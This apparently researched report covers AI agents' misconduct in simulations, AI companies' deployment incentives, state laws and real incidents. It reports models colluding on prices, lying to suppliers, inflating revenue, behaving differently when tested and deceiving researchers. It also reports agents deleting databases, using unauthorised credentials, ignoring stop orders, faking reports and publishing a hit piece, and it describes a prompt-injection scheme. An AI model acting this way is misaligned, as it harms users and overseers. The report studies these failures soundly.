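Fable 5, released in June, returned to the earlier pattern. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model lied about having a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never accepted them.

Five runs is a small sample, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in its own business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because two models equally prone to collusion would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent other agents six times as many emails, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails that coordinated prices was also more than twice Opus 4.8's.

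Some news reports on the next model, Opus 5, confused its results from running a vending machine alone with its results from the Arena, where models compete. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 alone, a record at the time, with no competitors to collude with. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes this balance to a competitive simulation, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presents it as the winning score in the Arena. The Japanese site TechFeed distinguishes the two sets of results. GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena round of 24 July with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

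It still behaved badly in the Arena. TechRepublic reports that it invented supplier bids, broke deals and ignored refund requests, and Andon Labs found that it proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. The other models also misbehaved. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, and Vending Times counted 14 broken agreements across the three models.

### The models of autumn 2026

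In September, Andon Labs tested Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, and none of them joined a cartel. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games without fixing prices.

All three did lie to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window at the time or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Opus 5.5 clearly lied by this standard when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. In another run, it claimed to be paying $1 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price.

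GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments, and a note like that can remain after the reasoning behind it is gone.

| Model | Average balance, running alone | Fixed prices with rivals | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Yes |
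| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7 | Yes, less often | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes, in all six games | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None reported | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | No | Yes |

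A lie can get a model a better deal in a single negotiation, but profit and misconduct have no simple relationship across models. The most profitable model never lied, while the second most profitable did.

### Inflating revenue in CoffeeBench

GPT-6 Astra looks less honest in CoffeeBench, which Sakana AI, a Tokyo laboratory, built with KPMG's Japanese audit firm. Six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days. Each firm starts with $7,000 and can message or trade with any other. The model under test runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 normally runs the other five firms. When the goal was to maximise net income, Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 over three runs, GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369, and the next best model, Opus 5.5, earned $5,577.

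Sugiura and colleagues then gave both roasters the same revenue target and varied the model running the rival. They wanted to see whether the agents would inflate their accounts, as human managers sometimes do when about to miss a target. One way to do this is a circular trade. If roaster A sells B a batch of coffee for $5,000 and B sells it back for the same price, each firm can report $5,000 of extra revenue, though neither has gained anything.

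GPT-6 Astra proposed circular trades at inflated prices. Sonnet 5.5 refused every proposal, but other rivals often accepted. The simulation's accounting rules remove most of the profit from such trades, so the revenue target is the likely reason for them. A test with a single agent would not have revealed this behavior, because the trades require a willing partner. A model that deals honestly with suppliers in one simulation may still keep dishonest accounts in another.

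### Why do they do it?

Telling agents that they will be judged only on their bank balance may bring out a tendency to cheat, since they gain from an invented quote and lose from a refund. But the instruction doesn't produce that tendency in every model. All the models on Vending-Bench 2 play for the same score, and their conduct differs widely. Andon Labs quotes an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, turning down collusion because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains".

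Andon Labs blames training that rewards bad behaviour, which is plausible given how reinforcement learning works. But these experiments compare finished models, so they can't show which part of the training caused the differences between them.

Another possible cause is the lack of enforcement. Agents in the Arena can report unfair behaviour to the management, but the management doesn't intervene, according to TechRepublic. Before joining one cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it, decided that the rules didn't forbid price coordination, and raised its drinks prices by about 34%. On another occasion it declined to collude because doing so was risky and "probably against the rules". Andon Labs concludes that when the model was honest, it was more from fear of consequences than from ethics.

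If that is right, management could prevent some cartels by fining them. Fines would do less to stop agents from lying to suppliers, which they also did when they ran their machines alone and had no rivals to report them. A real business can't count on enforcement to stop these lies either, because a supplier usually can't check an invented quote.

The models may also misbehave because they suspect they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". But it also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. If this suspicion were the whole explanation, fraud should have seemed just as harmless. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided misconduct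 an observer could easily detect, though developers may have trained it harder against obvious fraud.

### An agent that thinks everything is a test

Fable 5.2, released in November, was even more suspicious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognised Vending-Bench and recalled from the published paper that every product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a fixed sensitivity to price. It took a supplier's closure for a set-up and treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, as the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and refund demands. The model placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th. Caution about fake suppliers could explain the small orders, though nobody has shown this.

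Models can also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative. It comes from a single task, chosen because an earlier experiment had suggested that the wording mattered there.

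Vending-Bench could therefore make agents seem either worse or better behaved than they would be in a real shop. An agent may treat customers worse if it thinks they are imaginary, or behave better if it thinks someone is grading its conduct. Luna's and Mona's businesses don't resolve this question, because neither agent had rival agents to fix prices with.

### How Anthropic could call Opus 5 its least deceptive recent model

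On 25 July, one day after the Arena round, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models. TechFeed also reports that Opus 5 had a low misalignment score of 2.3 in Anthropic's own tests. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench results seem to contradict the announcement, because Opus 5 lied to suppliers and Opus 4.8 hadn't.

Both findings can be correct, because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's automated audit covers a wide range of situations, with roughly 2,000 scenarios in the version used for Opus 5.5 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). A model that is honest in almost all of them and lies mainly when bargaining for profit can have a low average rate of dishonesty and still behave badly in a vending business.

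An agent is also more likely to lie at least once in a longer simulation. Suppose a model lies in one message out of every 1,000. The chance of at least one lie is about 2% in a conversation where it sends 20 messages, and about 98% in a simulated year where it sends 4,000. An auditor who counts the share of short conversations containing a lie would rate this model as very honest, but a company that wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers all year should pay more attention to the yearly figure.

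Models also sometimes notice that the audit is a test. According to Anthropic's figures, cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Opus 5 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 32% of audit transcripts. Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, did so in 43%. Anthropic published little about whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, so outsiders can't tell how far a low deception score depends on the model knowing it was being tested.

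## Why are agents deployed before their behaviour is understood?

Companies sell agents whose behaviour they can't fully predict. In the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic warns investors that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Anthropic still sells them because customers pay well and it could lose ground to rivals if it stopped to study its agents for longer.

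### Revenue and investors

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them at least $10 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

These figures cover chatbots as well as agents, but agents can bring in more revenue under Anthropic's pricing. Usage-based sales supplied 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Because an agent resends its whole history on every pass, a job of a hundred passes can use as many tokens as 5,000 short questions to a chatbot, though reused text is cheaper. An agent uses no tokens while it waits for a person's approval.

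The company has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and $70 billion of this falls due within twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters like the third would bring in $67.8 billion in revenue, which wouldn't cover the $70 billion, let alone wages. Franzen points out that Anthropic may have to pay for computing it doesn't use, while many of its customers have made no long-term commitment.

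Investors expect growth to continue. Anthropic reportedly hopes to raise about $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, while investors are increasingly nervous about spending on AI (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). But in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that revenue growth fell from about 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. A new model that can do more paid work is an obvious way to speed up growth again.

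This pressure has limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so it could afford to delay a model by a few months. Other shareholders also can't force an early release by voting. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the company must weigh shareholders' profits against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Investors can still pay less for the shares, which would make the next data centre harder to finance.

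### Rivals

A lead in this market doesn't last long. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June but warned that the lead "could be fleeting". By October, Mowshowitz was attributing Anthropic's slower growth partly to users' dislike of its recent Opus models and the quality of OpenAI's Astra.

Competition has already changed Anthropic's safety policy. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to the newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Another newsletter, *Memorandum*, reports that Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. *Memorandum* calls this reasoning coherent but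 says every participant in every arms race reasons the same way. If all developers adopted this rule, only the leader would ever have to pause, and only until a rival overtook it.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, said that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, according to The State of AI.

### Customers

The companies that deploy agents have their own reasons to hurry. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that these companies are connecting agents to customer records, code repositories and financial software. Once they start, they tend to expand their use quickly. Anthropic puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that a typical group of customers now spends about nine times what it spent a year earlier.

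Some of that spending must reflect useful work, especially in programming. But many companies seem to be buying before any benefit has been proven. Fortune, citing Census Bureau surveys, reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses use AI, and that the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share hadn't grown. These surveys cover all kinds of AI, so they are only a rough guide to agents.

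In June 2025, the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or weak risk controls. Gartner's analysts thought hype was driving many early experiments, which fits the idea that managers fear being the last to adopt agents. Adoption surveys can't show whether managers are acting on that fear or making a reasonable bet that the technology will improve.

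### Open-source release

Developers also release agents early when no money is involved. The three people behind AgentGPT were building agents in their spare time, mainly for internal tools. When AutoGPT and BabyAGI became popular in 2023, the team decided to release their project to get feedback, VentureBeat reported. One of them said the team would add guardrails as the agents gained access to other tools. Such developers gain attention and free testing, both of which go mainly to whoever releases first.

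A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it after finding a fault, but a developer who has published an agent's code or a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Open release lets outsiders inspect and repair the software, but nobody can make every user install the repair.

### Two firms that would both rather wait

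Companies may release agents early even if all of them would prefer more testing. Suppose firms A and B have each finished an agent, and three more months of tests would find a fault that is expensive to repair after release. The table shows their profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B keeps testing | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps testing** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A releases now** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

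If A is certain that B will keep testing, A does best by testing too, because it earns 4 instead of 3. If A is certain that B will release, it should also release, since 2 is better than nothing. In practice A has to guess. If it thinks B will keep testing with probability *p*, its expected profits are:

- from testing: 4*p*
- from releasing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Testing is better for a firm only when *p*, the chance it gives that the other will wait, is above two-thirds. If each firm puts that chance at 60%, testing is worth 2.4 and releasing is worth 2.6. Both release because they don't trust each other enough, and each earns 2 when it could have earned 4. This can happen even though neither firm is reckless or wrong about the value of testing.

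Waiting is harder to justify when there are more competitors. If a single early release is enough to spoil the benefit of waiting, a firm with five rivals benefits only if all five also wait. Even if each is 90% likely to wait, the chance that they all will is 59%, which is below two-thirds.

The incentive to release early may also be stronger in reality than in this example. If releasing alone earned 5 instead of 3, A would release even if it were certain that B would wait, and trust would no longer solve the problem. Nobody has measured which version is closer to the AI industry. The version with the higher payoff is more likely to fit if the first firm to automate AI research would gain a large, lasting advantage.

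### What would make them wait

Liability reduces the profit from an early release. If a firm that releases now expects to pay *L* billion in compensation for the harm its agent does, testing is the better choice when *p* is above (2 − *L*)/3. If *L* is 1, the threshold falls from two-thirds to one-third, and the two firms in the example both wait. If *L* is above 2, each firm would test regardless of what it expected the other to do. Liability has this effect only if victims can establish who was responsible, and Franzen reports that Anthropic considers it unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it.

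Shared rules work mainly by raising *p*. If inspections make each firm 90% sure that the other will wait, testing is worth 3.6 and releasing is worth 2.9. In the harsher version, the rules would also need a penalty of more than 1 to cancel the gain from being the only firm to release.

At the start of December 2026, OpenAI asked for rules of this kind, which would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before pushing models past agreed limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model. It hasn't said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass, so rivals can't yet tell what OpenAI would be promising.

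An accident that becomes public could have the same effect as liability, by making customers unwilling to pay for a poorly tested agent. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently knew for months that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki before anyone disclosed it. During those months, the incident couldn't influence customers or competitors.

### The case for releasing early

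OpenAI has long argued that society is safer if AI arrives in small steps. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt to it and regulate it. If a company instead spent five years perfecting an agent in secret, everyone else would have to adapt to five years of change at once.

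Real use also reveals faults that tests miss. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one of every 100,000 tasks. An audit of 2,000 scenarios has about a 2% chance of catching it, whereas a million customer tasks would produce it about ten times. Test designers also fail to anticipate some situations, such as the forged board minutes that fooled Anthropic's vending-machine agent. If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, as Fable 5.2 seemed to, ordinary work may be the best place to see its usual behaviour.

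Delaying deployment also has drawbacks. Customers go without a tool that could save them time, and sometimes the loss is more serious. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown security flaws in well-protected systems. Withholding such a model keeps it from attackers, but also from defenders who could use it to fix those flaws first.

These are good arguments for early release when mistakes are visible, small and reversible. Programming often meets all three conditions. Automatic tests expose many errors, and a programmer can restore the earlier version of a file. Mona's order of 120 eggs for a café without a stove was a similar case, since the staff noticed at once and the loss was small.

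The arguments are much weaker when any of these conditions fails. If people notice only one mistake in ten, the million tasks in the example produce ten accidents, and people learn from only one of them. TechTarget notes that one of the cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems went undetected for months. An agent that emails a customer list to the wrong person can't retrieve it. Mistakes can also grow before anybody intervenes. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted by TechTarget, warns that an agent may make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it again.

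Releases must also be far enough apart for people to learn from them. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026 and was planning another model for October. Altman wanted to give businesses, courts and regulators time to adapt, but few of them could have done so between one release and the next.

The argument for gradual release therefore justifies some permissions much better than others. It supports letting an agent propose changes to code, which a programmer can reject, but gives little support for letting it delete a company's backups or move its money without approval, because the first mistake may be irreversible.

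### When companies hold back

OpenAI didn't release the October model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). But in internal tests it disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it was holding the model back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

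Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company's latest model had become more persistent but that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence is a large part of what customers pay for in an agent. An agent that tries another method when the first one fails will finish more jobs, but some of the methods it tries will be unauthorised.

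The decision shows that a leading company will give up a launch because of misalignment, even while racing competitors. How much it would sacrifice is unclear, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and still had a strong product to sell. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI also doesn't always hold back a model that reaches one of its own danger thresholds. It rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and released it with stronger safeguards.

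OpenAI has slowed down at earlier stages as well. After its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, it tied the pace of development to better monitoring and security, as described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It later paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said hurt its competitive position. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, but admitted that it couldn't yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A model that customers can't buy may still be working as an agent inside the company, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats this internal use as a separate stage with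 its own tests and monitoring.

In July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and now has 1,171. The signatories want the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory ways of controlling how fast automated AI research advances. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, although ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes the statement as a call to slow AI development.

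Their explanation, which matches the two-firm example, is that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no actor was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate rather than wait for the government.

The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. This suggests that leaders at competing companies would prefer to slow down if everyone did. But signing required very little of them, and their companies have kept releasing models since July. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that it won't pace development on its own, apart from steps such as admitting outside evaluators. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates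 AI research, which is the development the signatories want to be able to slow.

### What the state laws require

Three US states have passed laws covering the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. None of these laws requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part. If a critical safety incident occurs after release, they must report it to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees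 who report serious risks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' article *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect on the same day. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

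These laws could make companies somewhat more willing to wait, because rivals can see what a developer has promised in its published framework, and California can fine the developer for breaking those promises. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes during the third quarter of 2026. In the two-firm example, a penalty of that size would barely move the threshold from two-thirds.

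The laws also focus on disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that emptied one company's bank account would normally do far less damage than that.

Deployers therefore still make most decisions about everyday agents. A business that connects a model to its accounts has to decide which systems the agent can reach, which actions need approval, who reads the logs and how quickly somebody can switch the agent off. The three frontier laws don't require the business to test those arrangements before the agent starts work.

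## What harm have deployed agents done, and who is responsible for it?

When people have set agents up badly, the agents have mostly deleted data, which the owners recovered in the best-documented cases. One agent also published an attack on a volunteer programmer, which nobody could undo. Courts have decided very little about agents so far. But an agent is not a legal person, so responsibility falls on people and companies, most often on whoever deployed it.

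### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, spent 12 days building software with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-English requests. The agent could change the live database as well as the code under development. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything, but it deleted the live database. According to NDTV, Lemkin also accused it of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

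The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he later said the rollback had worked, in posts reproduced by LatestLY. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes suggest that the deletion was possible because the freeze was only an instruction to the model, which nothing in the software enforced.

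### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. The agent's rules prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account of what followed.

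The agent ran into a problem with a credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The volume contained the production database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

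The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the missing records from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered everything, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). Crane confirmed this, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

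The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, replied that narrower tokens existed but the company hadn't made the choice obvious. Either way, this token could do far more than manage domains. Railway's website also gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its interface for programs deleted data immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for both the website and the interface.

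When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible apology whether or not it describes what happened. If the explanation is right, the deletion was partly due to incompetence. But the agent also used a credential nobody had given it for the task, which would have been unauthorised even if its guess had been correct.

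### An attack on a software maintainer

In early 2026 an anonymous operator set up an agent called MJ Rathbun to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. The operator put the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, including one on GitHub, and had it write a blog. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to reply without asking first.

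The agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change because the project requires that a human understand any new code. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica made things worse by covering the story with quotations attributed to him that it later admitted an AI tool had fabricated. The agent apologised but left its post online. Its operator kept it running for six days after the attack, and it became inactive only after Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down.

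The operator denies ordering the post or reading it beforehand, but this account can't be checked. The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a programming "God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, so nobody knows who wrote each line. Shambaugh's own estimate is a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Running the agent on an isolated machine protected the operator's private data, but it didn't protect Shambaugh because the agent could still post to a public blog.

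### A professor's lecture notes

On 4 November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude had access to his course files and deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. He recovered them from Dropbox, which stores earlier versions of files. Cross (2026) points out in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Claude couldn't reach those earlier versions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude blamed its own "carelessness", an apology that doesn't explain the technical cause.

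Cross gives a clearer cause for a deletion in September, when Claude Code removed about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds. The user had told it to modify only a test copy. But Windows lets one folder act as a link to another, and such a link caused the agent to misjudge where the copy ended. It deleted 466 files a second, so a person watching would have had little chance to save many of them.

A similar story about email is harder to verify. Krueger (2026) writes in *Rogue AI is already here* that Summer Yue, an AI safety director at Meta, told her agent not to act without her approval, then watched it delete her emails in bulk and ignore repeated commands to stop. Krueger, who campaigns for a global halt to advanced AI development, tells the story second-hand and doesn't mention whether Yue recovered the emails.

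### Why small errors became large ones

These agents had access to far more than their tasks required and acted too quickly for anyone to intervene, so their mistakes did more damage than a person usually does by deleting the wrong file. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told TechTarget that the "blast radius" of a mistake grows once an agent has access to data, tools and outside systems.

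Suppose an agent makes a destructive mistake in one of every 10,000 tasks. If it can reach only a test project worth $5,000, and the owner can undo 95% of deletions, the expected loss is 0.0001 × $5,000 × 0.05, or 2.5 cents per task. If it can reach data worth $500,000 and deletions are permanent, the expected loss is $50 per task, 2,000 times as much with the same error rate. To cut that loss from $50 to 2.5 cents by improving the model alone, a developer would have to reduce its error rate to one in 20 million tasks.

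This is why the most useful repairs changed the systems around the model. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about who was at fault, but both want tokens that permit only what the task requires. Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. These measures wouldn't have helped Shambaugh much, because publishing posts was part of the agent's job and copies of a post can survive after it is deleted.

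### Prompt injection

An attacker can use prompt injection to deliberately cause the same kinds of damage as these accidents. This works because the model processes its owner's instructions as part of the same text as everything else it reads, such as web pages, emails and code comments, and has no completely reliable way to tell which parts it should obey.

A commenter on Shambaugh's blog suggested an attack on unwanted agents that requires no technical skill. Maintainers could tell the agents that their code will be accepted only if they first send bitcoin or post spam on their own blogs. An agent trying to get its code accepted might comply, at its owner's expense.

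Developers train models to resist such instructions, but an attacker can try repeatedly, so even an attack that rarely works can eventually succeed. Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage here too. An agent that reads strangers' emails but can't send money or delete files can still be fooled, though the attacker can do much less harm.

### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows how often agents cause damage, because there is no public record of the total number of accidents or of tasks agents performed. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products to prevent such damage, so it has an interest in finding cases. Suppose these were a tenth of all the cases in a year. The accident rate would be about two per million tasks if agents performed a billion tasks that year, and 188 per million if they performed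 ten million.

Many accidents never reach the news. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a short post on Railway's support forum, the user johanstivenrengifo describes asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, after which it deleted the database and a disk containing about 400 MB of backups. The post is the only public trace of the incident.

The largest databases rely on published reports and cover much more than accidents with agents. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to compile entries from news articles. Its about 18,935 entries include deepfake scams, a forecast of job losses in Germany and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. A rise in the total could therefore reflect more news coverage as easily as more accidents.

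Entries can also preserve early mistakes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) records "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. The AI Incident Database groups reports of the same event, and its headline for the attack on Shambaugh describes it as "allegedly" published by MJ Rathbun. But the report filed there, AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), is Shambaugh's first post, written before the operator came forward. Such databases are useful for learning how agents fail and finding cases to investigate, but they can't show whether agents are becoming safer.

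### Why the agent itself isn't liable

A legal person, such as a company, can own property, make contracts and be sued. AI agents are not legal persons. An agent has no money of its own to pay compensation, and recognising it as a person could let its owner avoid paying.

When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable, because a company is responsible for the information on its website, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. A German court has also refused to treat a company's chatbot as a third party, though it allowed an appeal, DLA Piper (2026) reports. Both cases concern false statements by chatbots, which are a simpler matter than an agent deleting or buying something.

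Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon's website for users, under laws against unauthorised computer access. A district court barred the assistant from the site in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August because it found that Amazon was unlikely to win, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, according to Ravia and Hammer's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent* (2026).

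The ruling helps developers, but it is narrow. It concerns a preliminary ban and the meaning of "access" in two statutes. It also relied on the court's finding, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), that the assistant depended on directions from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers. A court might rule differently on an agent that chooses its own targets for days.

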